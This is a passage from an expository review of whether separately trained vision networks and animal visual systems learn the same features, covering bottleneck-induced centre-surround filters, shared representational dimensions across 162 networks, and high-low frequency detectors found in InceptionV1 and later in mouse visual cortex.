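Image classifiers usually learn oriented edge filters in their early layers and lack the centre-surround stage found in the retina. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, suspected that this stage was missing because the classifiers have nothing like the optic nerve, which has to carry everything the eye detects through a limited number of fibres.

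Lindsey and colleagues built convolutional networks, in which each layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the image. The output of one filter across all positions is called a channel. Two layers represented the retina, and up to four more represented the visual areas of the brain. Most layers had 32 channels, but the number at the retina's output varied from 32 down to 1. They trained ten networks of each design to classify small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories such as horses and trucks.

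When the retina's output had 32 channels, most of its filters were oriented. When it had only 4, 2 or 1, the filters became centre-surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer, which had 32 channels. Many of the oriented units combined centre-surround units that lay along a line, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for the visual cortex. The exception was networks with no convolutional layers after the retina, whose filters varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

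A narrow output limits both the total number of units and the number of different filters, so either limit could have produced the centre-surround filters. Lindsey and colleagues therefore let each output unit learn its own filter while keeping the total number of units small. The units still became centre-surround, and they fell into two clusters, one responding to light centres and the other to dark ones. These clusters correspond to the retina's ON and OFF cells, although the researchers had not specified two types.

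The number of layers after the bottleneck also affected the retina's output. With more layers, the output was closer to a simple linear filtering of the image and kept more information about it. With fewer, the retina had to do part of the object recognition itself, so its output was less linear and lost more information, but the categories were easier to separate.

Lindsey and colleagues see a parallel with animals. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse seems to detect predators overhead, whereas the most common one in primates, the midget cell, is close to a linear filter. But both animals have cells of both kinds, and Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, points out that species also differ in habitat, prey and their use of other senses. Networks can all be trained on the same images and task, which removes these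 differences. Slapik trained networks with two to five layers on CIFAR-10, with no bottleneck, and found that the first-layer filters of the shallowest networks were the most selective for particular images and categories. So what the first layer detects depends partly on how many layers follow it, even when the images are the same.

### Opponency that comes and goes

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) trained 2,490 networks based on Lindsey's design, most of them on colour images. They counted a unit as colour-opponent if it responded more strongly to some hues than to a black image, and less strongly to others. They counted a unit as spatially opponent if it passed the same test with striped patterns, a category that includes both centre-surround and oriented filters.

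As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of its units that were colour-opponent rose to nearly 100%, and most were also spatially opponent. Units in the next layer became less opponent. Harris and colleagues then changed the training images.

| Training | Spatial opponency at the bottleneck | Colour opponency at the bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 in colour | Nearly universal when narrow | Nearly universal when narrow |
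| CIFAR-10 with the colour channels shuffled at random in each image | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Photographs of house numbers | Common | Much less common |
| None (random weights) | Absent | Absent |

After shuffling, each image still has three different colour channels, but particular colours no longer go with particular objects. House numbers come in any colour, so colour is little help in reading them. In both cases, the networks had the same architecture and receptors, but comparing colours was less useful for the task. The results are hard to explain if opponency is part of the best description of any visible scene. They also show that receptor overlap isn't enough to produce opponency when the task makes no use of colour.

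The particular colours varied too. Most opponent units compared the red, green and blue channels of the image file and did not reproduce primate colour axes. When Harris and colleagues rotated all the hues by 90 degrees, one group of units that had responded most strongly to orange-red shifted its peak response by exactly that amount.

The bottleneck had a weaker effect in networks trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs with many more categories. Opponency increased only in the narrowest networks and was less common overall. But these networks classified at most 20% of the images correctly, so they may not have learned enough for a fair test. In networks that learned a six-category set of larger photographs well, opponent units were common again, but the clear division of labour between layers appeared only with a single-channel bottleneck.

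### The best motion detector depends on the noise

Efficient coding theory is about how to preserve information. Another approach is to work out which circuit would best perform a specific task, such as estimating the speed of an image. The review *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024) favours no single theory of what motion circuits optimise. Researchers have chosen different goals and constraints for different animals.

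The best way to estimate motion depends on how noisy the signals are. With little noise, one can divide the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space. If brightness at a point changes by 50 units per second, and differs by 10 units per degree across the image, the image is moving at 5 degrees per second. But where the image is nearly uniform, the change across space is close to zero, and a little noise can make the estimate very inaccurate. With a lot of noise, the best method is to multiply a delayed signal from one point by the signal from a neighbouring point, as the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector does.

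Image statistics may also explain two similarities between flies and mice that motion detection doesn't strictly require. Both animals have detectors tuned to four directions. Clark and Fitzgerald suggest this could be because natural scenes have most of their contrast along the horizontal and vertical axes, combined with the way images flow past a moving animal. Both also process brightening and darkening separately, which may be because scenes usually contain a few points much brighter than average and many that are slightly darker, so light and dark signals provide different evidence about motion.

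*Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* (Fitzgerald and Clark, 2015) tested this by moving natural images at speeds typical of a walking fly and tuning five model circuits to estimate the speed. Separate ON and OFF channels made the estimates more accurate. The models were not fitted to the behaviour of flies, but four of the five correctly predicted which way flies turn, and roughly how strongly, when they see certain artificial patterns. The standard detector predicts no response to these patterns, because they contain correlations among three points but none between pairs.

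This makes the similarity between flies and mice less surprising, since both see scenes with these asymmetries. It doesn't establish that their circuits are the best possible, because each model compared was only the best of its own design.

The form of the whole eye may also depend on the task. In 2025 Tiwary and colleagues reported simulations in which agents evolved both their eyes and the networks that processed the signals. Under the same physics, agents that had to find their way through a maze evolved distributed eyes resembling compound eyes, while agents that had to tell objects apart evolved sharper, camera-like ones. However, as in any such simulation, the designers decided which kinds of eye could evolve.

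### Waves from symmetry alone

Marchetti and colleagues derive striped filters from symmetry, without assuming that resources are limited. A cat is still a cat if it moves to the left, so a classifier's answer should not change when the image shifts. *Symmetry and Universality*, the abstract of a talk on this approach, describes a proof that networks trained on tasks requiring such invariance must learn harmonics, which for shifts are waves.

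A ring of four pixels with brightness *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ shows why waves are useful here. Suppose one unit computes *c* = *x*₀ − *x*₂ and another computes *s* = *x*₁ − *x*₃. Their weights form the same wave, shifted by one pixel. If the image shifts by one pixel, so that *x*₃ moves to the first place, the units compute *x*₃ − *x*₁ = −*s* and *x*₀ − *x*₂ = *c*. The sum of their squares, *c*² + *s*², stays the same, so a later unit that computes this sum gives the same response wherever the pattern is on the ring.

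The proof covers a broad class of architectures, and it explains agreement between networks trained on different data, provided their tasks have the same symmetry. But the harmonics of shifts extend across the whole image, like the gratings and principal components described above, whereas a Gabor filter fades at its borders. Something else, such as sparseness or the small filters built into a convolutional network, has to keep the filter local.

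### What Gabor filters reveal about their causes

Many different objectives can therefore produce edge filters, so the filters alone don't show which one was responsible. Harris and colleagues list learning systems that developed them while separating images into independent components, classifying photographs or judging the curvature of simple computer-generated surfaces. Olshausen and Field expected from the start that other objectives would give similar results. Centre-surround filters also have several possible causes. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier models that produced them by limiting the number of synapses, or by combining noise with a penalty on neural activity. When they tried combining noise with an activity penalty in their own networks, without a bottleneck, the filters stayed oriented.

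Finding Gabor filters in a network or a brain is therefore weak evidence about what it optimises. If 90% of networks trained for sparse coding and 90% of those trained to classify images had them, finding them in an unknown network would not change the odds between the two objectives. But their appearance under so many objectives strengthens the case for universality in the first layer, because almost any network that learns from natural images should then have them.

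This robustness may not extend to deeper layers. A first-layer filter works directly on pixels, whose statistics are much the same in any large collection of photographs. The inputs to a later layer depend on what the earlier layers have learned, and its outputs are closer to the task. Networks might therefore share features only in the first layer, although Olah and colleagues thought that would be odd. None of the derivations above predicts a detector for curves, fur or dogs' heads.

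Harris and colleagues describe models that extend efficient coding beyond the first layer by applying it in several stages. These models develop units for more abstract properties, such as texture and the location of objects. They show that image statistics can favour some deeper features, but they don't show that networks trained for other purposes will learn the same ones.

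## Which features do separately trained vision networks share?

The first layer of a vision network is the easiest to compare, because its filters work directly on pixels and researchers can display each one as a small image. Besides Gabor filters, it usually contains filters tuned to colour. In later layers, a unit's weights apply to the outputs of the previous layer, whose units come in a different order and mixture in each network. Most studies therefore compare what the units respond to rather than their weights.

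### Matching units one by one

*Convergent Learning* compared four separately trained copies of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The researchers paired each unit with the best-correlated unit in the same layer of another copy. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Even in the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart.

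This procedure lets several units share a partner. When the researchers instead required each unit to have its own partner, some pairs were almost unrelated. This may be because one copy uses, for example, six units to represent faces and another uses five, which leaves one unit without a good match even though both copies may represent faces equally well.

Olah and colleagues focused on establishing what a few features detect. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. When the researchers gradually rotated a curve, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew. They also replaced the learned weights with hand-set ones, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network too, all image classifiers with quite different designs. For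 these networks they mainly offered pictures of the matching units, which is much weaker evidence than they had for InceptionV1. The other feature they saw recur was the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other.

The family of curve detectors found among InceptionV1's individual units had gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps. The network represented these curves without having a separate unit for each. Therefore, if a unit in one network has no matching unit in another, that is only weak evidence that the second network lacks the feature.

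*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended unit matching to eight networks with different architectures: one classifier, three networks that had learned from images without labels, one network trained to match images with text, and three image generators. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and showed them to the other networks. They then compared units from all layers, using maps of where in each image each unit was active. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Typically about 50 shared concepts remained, such as object contours, noses and the colour red.

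The matches were good enough to control what a generator drew. When the researchers adjusted a cat generator's input until its units matched their partners' response to a photograph of a dog, the generator drew a cat in the dog's pose. But the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weak match can qualify if the alternatives are even weaker. Fifty concepts are also few compared with the thousands of units in such networks.

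*Rosetta Neurons* takes the result as a sign that certain visual concepts are inherent in the natural world. However, six of the eight networks were trained on ImageNet, so some of the concepts may be regularities of that dataset.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers. They showed each network 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the layer just before the output. These layers have different numbers of units, so the researchers compared how the networks grouped the photographs. For every pair of photographs *i* and *j*, they calculated

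similarity(*i*, *j*) = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

where *d* is the distance between the two photographs in the network's activations and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two photographs with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and very distant ones have a similarity close to 0.

The next step was to approximate each network's similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a loading of zero or more on each dimension. The estimated similarity of two photographs is the product of their loadings on each dimension, added up across all the dimensions. Suppose a network had only two dimensions, one for vehicles and one for red things. If a fire engine has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, and a blue lorry has 0.9 and 0, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.72. A strawberry with loadings of 0 and 0.6 has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire engine.

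A dimension is thus a list of 22,248 loadings, and the lists can be compared directly because every network saw the same photographs. For each pair of networks, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and scored each match by the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. They shuffled the photographs 1,000 times to estimate the scores expected by chance, then rescaled the results so that 0 meant no better than chance. A dimension's universality score is its average score across the other 161 networks.

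Like other comparisons based on distances, this test is unaffected by rotations, so a high score shows that networks group the same images together, but not that their units match.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with a mean of 0.196. A score of 0.54 could come from a close match in about half of the networks or a moderate match in all of them. To estimate the highest realistic score, Mahner and colleagues repeated the approximation on the same network from different starting values. The typical agreement was 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of this ceiling. They did not retrain any networks, and a ceiling that included the effects of retraining would probably be lower.

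To find out what the dimensions represented, the researchers chose 1,059 typical ones and showed raters the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each. The raters decided whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

| Raters' judgement | Least shared dimensions | Most shared dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clear common property | 78% | 4% |
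| A concept, alone or with a visual property | At most 22% | 80% |

These judgements are partly subjective, and an individual rater typically agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time. But a check without raters gave the same result. The more widely networks shared a dimension, the better a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings predicted its loadings (a correlation of 0.68). Simple image statistics, such as contrast and colour, predicted shared dimensions no better than unshared ones.

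The choice of layer and photographs probably contributes to this result. The layer before a classifier's output has to separate categories, and the photographs included 12 from each category. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, widely shared dimensions were again more conceptual than the rest, but the relationship was weaker.

### Which networks share the most?

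A network's average score was almost unrelated to its size or ImageNet accuracy. Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task, architecture had no statistically significant effect either, though some groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The training task mattered more. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks that had the same architecture and training images but were each trained on a different visual task. All scored low for sharing features with other networks, though the ones that classified objects or scenes scored highest and the one that removed noise from images scored lowest. In a separate group of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

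Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality and that it reflects a general property of learned vision. The shared-pressures view could also explain their results, because the score measures agreement with this particular collection of networks, many of which had learned to classify or describe everyday photographs. A network with an unusual task may score low because the collection contains few others like it. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours tasks people find useful.

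### Are the unshared dimensions noise?

Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how widely networks share a dimension and how much it matters to a network. They removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the network's similarities. This loss had a correlation of 0.01 with how widely networks share the dimension. The result is some evidence against there being one best description of the visible world. If there were one, the dimensions that networks don't share should be errors, and they should shrink as networks improve.

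The unshared dimensions account for as much of the way a network arranges images as the shared ones do. This makes it harder to dismiss them as noise, because noise would then make up a large part of what good networks represent. More accurate networks also did not have higher scores than less accurate ones, so this collection shows no sign that the unshared part shrinks as networks improve.

A defender of the view can reply that raters saw no pattern in most of the least shared dimensions, as we'd expect if they were noise. Removing a dimension tests its effect on the distances between images, not on the network's answers, so the output layer might ignore the dimension. Some of these dimensions may also be products of the method. Mahner and colleagues note that non-negative dimensions can't recover features in superposition, and a few dimensions changed a lot when they repeated the approximation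 on the same network.

The shared-pressures view predicts that the differences are systematic, but this study does not show that either. A direct test would check whether networks with similar training have the same unusual dimensions.

### What untrained networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues also analysed untrained versions of all 79 distinct architectures in their collection.

| Comparison | Mean universality score |
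| --- | --- |
| Trained networks with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with trained ones | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |

The untrained networks had little in common with the trained ones but agreed with one another at least as much as the trained ones did. The amount of agreement is therefore arguably not evidence of learning, since random networks that process the same images will group them in similar ways. The change in which dimensions the networks share is stronger evidence, because training replaced one shared set with another, and random weights cannot explain the new set.

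Recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, support this distinction. Trained networks with higher universality scores predicted the region's activity better, with a correlation of 0.74. Among untrained networks the correlation was only 0.06. The difference was smaller for human behaviour. When people chose the odd one out of three photographs, the correlation between a network's universality score and how well it predicted their choices was 0.76 for trained networks and 0.67 for untrained ones.

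### Shared dimensions and the brain

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, made a similar comparison with brain scans of eight people who had all viewed the same 872 photographs. They split the networks' activations into a total of over 200,000 principal components. They measured each component's universality by how accurately, on average, a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it. This is a looser test than one-to-one matching because the prediction can combine any mixture of units.

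Even among 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, most components scored near zero. A small minority scored close to 1, and these were the ones that brain activity predicted best. The pattern was similar for 19 networks with different architectures and for nine with the same architecture but different tasks. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal components with little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. The untrained networks they tested also had widely shared components, but these resembled brain activity much less.

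The finding that most components are unshared is based on counting each one equally, whether it accounts for a large part of a layer's variance or almost none. Most of the variance could still be shared.

A shared architecture is a less likely explanation for agreement between networks and brains than for agreement between networks. But the monkey and human results are not independent, because both species inherited their visual cortex from a common primate ancestor. People also took the photographs that the networks learned from. Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks given extra training to match human similarity judgements, and the universality score rose in eight of them. Human judgements may therefore closely match what these networks have in common. This could be because people and networks both describe the world well, or because people chose what the networks would learn.

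### Comparing the weights

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights learned by versions of VGG-11, a classifier with eight convolutional layers. The weights in each layer combine neighbouring positions in the image and mix the channels from the previous layer.

For the first job, they looked for the basic patterns that make up a layer's filters. They found the same few patterns in every layer from the second onwards, for three filter sizes and three sets of photographs, even when they gave the training images random labels.

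They then fixed these patterns and trained networks that could learn only how to mix channels. To compare two such networks, they rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights. In the fur and metal example, this would rotate one layer's axes back onto the other's. They checked whether the units of both layers, taken as a group, used the same directions. A score of 0 meant no more overlap than a random rotation would give, and a score of 1 meant as much overlap as two samples from the same population of units would have.

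Networks trained on different photographs learned similar weights over a range of layers, even when their training sets had no categories in common. Two networks trained on different random labels also resembled each other as far as the fifth layer. But a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity score of only about 0.2. The photographs and the architecture were the same in both cases, so the weights also depend on whether the labels correspond to anything in the images.

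This complicates a conclusion that Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) draw in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They followed pairs of networks through training and found that nearly all the agreement between the networks' activations appeared during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. They infer that image statistics and architecture drive the agreement more than the final solution to the task does, which would count against the contravariance principle. However, one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled photographs, and they did not establish when during that pass the agreement appeared, so the labels could already have had a large effect.

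### Do early layers agree more than late ones?

The studies don't all give the same answer, and they measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | Change with depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Convergent Learning* | Single units in copies of one network | Highest in the first layer, lowest in the fourth of five |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Layers after reordering the units, rotating the layer or applying any linear map | Falls on all three measures |
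| Mahner and colleagues | Dimensions of image similarity | Falls from 0.377 in early layers to 0.196 before the output |
| Guth and Ménard | Directions that the weights draw on | Fades gradually |
| Chen and Bonner | Principal components | No strong trend |

Chen and Bonner's test is lenient, but that can't fully explain their result, because Kapoor and colleagues saw a decline even when they allowed any linear map. A more likely reason is that Chen and Bonner looked at how the scores were distributed over individual components. They found some highly universal components at every depth, including the deepest layers they examined, and these can remain even when average agreement falls.

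The decline is also hard to interpret, because early layers have an advantage that doesn't come from learning. Kapoor and colleagues found that the earliest layers of two networks already agreed closely before training, and that training sometimes reduced the agreement slightly. An untrained early layer computes something close to a linear function of the image, so two such layers still share most of the information in the image. Part of the 0.377 in early layers may therefore not come from learned features. Mahner and colleagues can't rule this out, because they ran their untrained control only on the layer before the output.

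The difference between early and deeper layers is clearer on unusual images. Kapoor and colleagues tested pairs of ImageNet classifiers on 17 altered sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with distorted colours. The two networks' early layers matched about as well as on ordinary photographs, but their deeper layers matched less well. The drop was largest on the sets where the networks made the most mistakes.

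### Networks without convolutions

Part of the agreement between convolutional networks could come from their use of the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and learn which patches to combine, also fit the general pattern. Mahner and colleagues found no reliable difference between transformers and convolutional networks in how widely other networks shared their dimensions, and Chen and Bonner found their universal components in a set of networks that included both. When Kapoor and colleagues compared transformers that differed only in their seed, agreement again fell with depth.

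To test whether single units correspond across networks, Kapoor and colleagues matched units before and after randomly rotating one network's activations. If units have real counterparts, the rotation should make the matches worse. It almost always did in convolutional networks. For VGG19 trained on ImageNet, the best score in any layer fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The rotation made no measurable difference in the transformers, so their units matched no better than arbitrary directions.

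Kapoor and colleagues concluded that transformers have no shared axes, but they examined only the class token, a summary of the image that the transformer updates from layer to layer. This token is part of the residual stream, whereas the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi predict matching units only inside the layers, after the nonlinear function. *Rosetta Neurons* reports partners for units at that point in two vision transformers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also pairs units, at four model sizes, between transformers that generate images and transformers trained to match images with captions. These examples don't show how common such pairs are, but applying the rotation test to these inner units would show whether they match better than arbitrary directions do.

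## A detector found in networks first and in mice later

In the comparisons so far, researchers measured networks and brains and then looked for what they had in common. A harder test is to find a feature in networks that nobody has seen in an animal, and then find it in an animal. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that such a success would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors couldn't provide it, because neuroscientists already thought animals had them. But some neuroscientists had suggested the high-low frequency detector to the team as another candidate. Six years later, a study of the mouse visual cortex reported neurons that resemble this detector.

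### Fine on one side, coarse on the other

InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in one layer, about a third of the way through the network. Each responds to a fine pattern on one side of its receptive field and a coarse pattern on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues write in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) that they would not have expected such units. The photographs that most strongly activate one detector include a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. The detectors can also respond where the texture changes but no object ends, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

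The researchers rotated artificial images that had a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. Each unit responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. A plain line would need only 180 degrees because it looks the same after a half turn, while a half turn of these images swaps the fine and coarse sides.

The weights show that the strongest inputs to all the detectors come from the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. Schubert and colleagues summarised each group as a weighted sum of its units and tested the sums on artificial textures. One sum responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the texture's orientation had little effect on either. A detector's orientation therefore comes from where the two groups excite it and where they inhibit it.

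In simplified form, a detector for fine texture on the left computes

(*H* on the left − *H* on the right) + (*L* on the right − *L* on the left)

where *H* is the response of the fine (high-frequency) component and *L* that of the coarse (low-frequency) one. The total then passes through a ReLU.

| Image | *H* left, right | *L* left, right | Total | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
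| Fine left, coarse right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the arrangement gives a detector for another angle, built from the same two components.

In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find the borders of objects. Eight of the 20 units there with the strongest weights from them take part in boundary detection. These later units often respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail. They also use ordinary edges and colour contrast, so a change of texture is only one of several clues.

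### The same construction in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network. In all four networks, the detectors appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The weights in AlexNet, the residual network and InceptionV3 showed that the detectors again combined a fine and a coarse component with opposite signs. A narrow stage just before the detectors in InceptionV1 could have forced the weights into a few simple components, but the pattern also appeared in networks without such a stage.

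This is better evidence than matching activations alone, because it compares how several networks compute a feature as well as what excites it. It partly meets the standard Olah and colleagues set, but it traces only one step of the circuit in the other networks.

All these networks are convolutional image classifiers, and the main examples were trained on ImageNet. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places had candidate detectors for three directions, which is suggestive but not a full family. The detectors might partly reflect how people take photographs, since Olah and colleagues thought they were especially useful when the background is out of focus. The count of fifteen may be too low because it covers only single units. Gorton showed that this kind of count was too low for curve detectors.

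### Testing a model's images on living cells

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) began their mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, with a different question, asking which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. Textbooks describe two types of cell in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to stripes of one orientation only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places, while complex cells respond wherever the bands fall. Researchers established this mostly by showing animals stripes, so they could have missed tolerance for other kinds of change.

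The team showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons with a microscope that detects calcium activity. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses. The model used the same three convolutional layers for all the neurons, and a separate set of weights for each neuron to turn the layers' output into a predicted response. They then compared predicted and recorded responses to photographs they had kept out of training. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation was 0.71, where 1 is the best score that the noise in a neuron's responses allows.

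The model made it possible to test far more images than a mouse could view. For each neuron they selected, the researchers first adjusted an image until the predicted response was as high as possible. They then generated 20 more images, starting from noisy copies of this best image and minimising

average of max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

Here *r* is the predicted response to the best image and *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to the *i*th new one. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards differences between the images. Using the smallest distance instead of the average prevents the images from forming a few groups of near-copies. For simulated cells, the method produced nearly identical striped patches for simple cells and patches with shifted stripes for complex cells,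 as expected.

The next day, the team showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% the model had predicted. The team had chosen neurons that tolerated a lot of variation, but they report that the findings also held for neurons picked at random from those with reliable, predictable responses.

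Resemblance to the best image alone does not explain why the 20 images worked, because control images that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, drew much weaker responses. Photographs chosen in this way drew responses 63% as strong as the 20 images did, and artificially altered copies of the best image drew responses 55% as strong. A simple classifier could also tell from the activity of the recorded neurons which of two images a mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80%, where chance was 50%. This suggests that mice can tell the 20 images apart, even though their vision is not very sharp.

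### A receptive field in two parts

For many neurons, one region stayed the same in all 20 images, while the other contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new images by keeping the fixed region and filling the other with random pieces of the neuron's preferred texture. Living neurons responded to these 86% as strongly as to the original 20. When texture filled the whole receptive field, they responded only 31% as strongly.

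Both regions contributed to the response, but the textured region contributed more. Covering the fixed region of the best image left 74% of the response, whereas covering the textured region left 33%. The covering left some of each region visible, so these figures probably understate how much each region contributes.

The textured region preferred finer detail in about three-quarters of the 1,200 neurons analyzed, and only about 5% showed the reverse. To test whether neurons prefer borders between fine and coarse areas, the researchers took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most effective image contained a border.

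| Difference across the border in the most effective image | Share of neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Width of the stripes only | 39.2% |
| Orientation of the stripes only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The most effective images also tended to have the finer stripes in the textured region, whether that region was the bird or the background. Like the units in InceptionV1, the neurons respond to a change in texture rather than to objects themselves.

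However, the researchers ran this test only in the model. In live tests the neurons responded to two-part images, but nobody varied the fineness of each part separately. Even in the model, fineness seems to have a modest effect when other details vary. The median correlation between fineness and predicted response was 0.09 for pieces of natural photographs in the textured region and −0.14 for those in the fixed region.

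### How alike are the two detectors?

| Property | Detector in InceptionV1 | Two-part neuron in the mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine side | Responds to fine textures in general | Responds to any piece of one preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Responds to coarse patterns in general | Responds best to one pattern in one position |
| Balance | The two components have nearly symmetric weights | The textured side has more effect |
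| Orientation | The family covers every angle | Not tested |
| Use | Helps to detect object boundaries in the next layer | Probably helps to separate objects from backgrounds |

The network and the mouse differ most clearly on the coarse side. In the network, the component behind it responds to coarse patterns in general, so a pattern's exact position should matter little. In the mouse, however, images in which both regions could shift were less effective than images with one fixed region. The fine sides aren't identical either, since replacing a neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's reduced its response to 74%.

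The fairest comparison would generate 20 varied images for each of InceptionV1's fifteen units in the same way. Schubert and colleagues did something similar for one unit and found that the contrast between fine and coarse remained in every image, but they did not measure how far each side could shift.

The similarity is also in what excites the cells, not in how their inputs produce the response. Ding and colleagues did use a detailed wiring map of one mouse's visual cortex to compare 19 neurons with the cells they sent signals to, 706 pairs in all. The receiving cells tended to tolerate more variation than the sending cells. On a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for nearby cells that the neurons could have connected to but did not. This small difference fits the old idea that tolerance builds up in stages,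 but it does not show whether a fine and a coarse component combine to make a two-part neuron.

### Could the method have created the match?

The researchers modelled the neurons with a convolutional network, the type of network in which the detector was first found. The difference between 86% for two-part images and 31% for full textures was measured in living neurons, whose responses do not depend on the model. Without those measurements, it would be a serious objection that the images might reflect what the network responds to rather than what the neurons respond to. Alexander Ecker, a member of the team, makes the same point in the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), calling the images "not fantasies of our AI model".

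Other checks make it unlikely that the two-part receptive field is an artifact of the method. The simulated simple and complex cells went through the same kind of model and did not acquire a strong preference for borders. A different model architecture produced similar images for the same neurons. Recordings with electrodes, which don't rely on calcium signals, gave similar measures of two-part structure. These checks give less support to the preference for borders between fine and coarse stripes, because the evidence for it still depends on the model's predictions.

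Many of the networks with these detectors learned from ImageNet. The mice did not learn to see from it, so its photographs cannot explain why their neurons have two-part receptive fields. For the same reason, the blurred backgrounds that photographers like are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the detector. But using its photographs to test the mice did limit the search. A model that has learned only from responses to photographs may miss preferences for patterns that photographs rarely contain, and those could be the preferences that mice and networks do not share.

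The researchers do not seem to have been looking for the network's detector. An early conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), describes neurons that tolerate shifts in only part of their receptive field, but it mentions neither high-low frequency detectors nor differences between fine and coarse regions. The two groups were not completely separate, since Olah and colleagues thanked the neuroscientist Sophia Sanborn for discussing links with neuroscience, and she later became a co-author of the mouse paper. But she is not listed on the 2022 abstract, so the two-part finding probably did not begin with the prediction.

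This makes it less likely that the researchers found the detector because they hoped to, but it also means the experiment was not designed to test the prediction. Someone who compares a new type of neuron with the hundreds of units in a network will probably find one that looks similar. The 2020 essay reduces this problem because it singled out the detector in advance, although it did not specify how close a match would have to be to count.

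### How much the mouse paper claims

The published paper briefly notes in its discussion that the two-part neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and suggests that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. It reports no measurements of network units. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), went further, suggesting that "universal visual representations" govern both brains and artificial networks. The published abstract leaves this out, and the narrower claim fits the evidence better.

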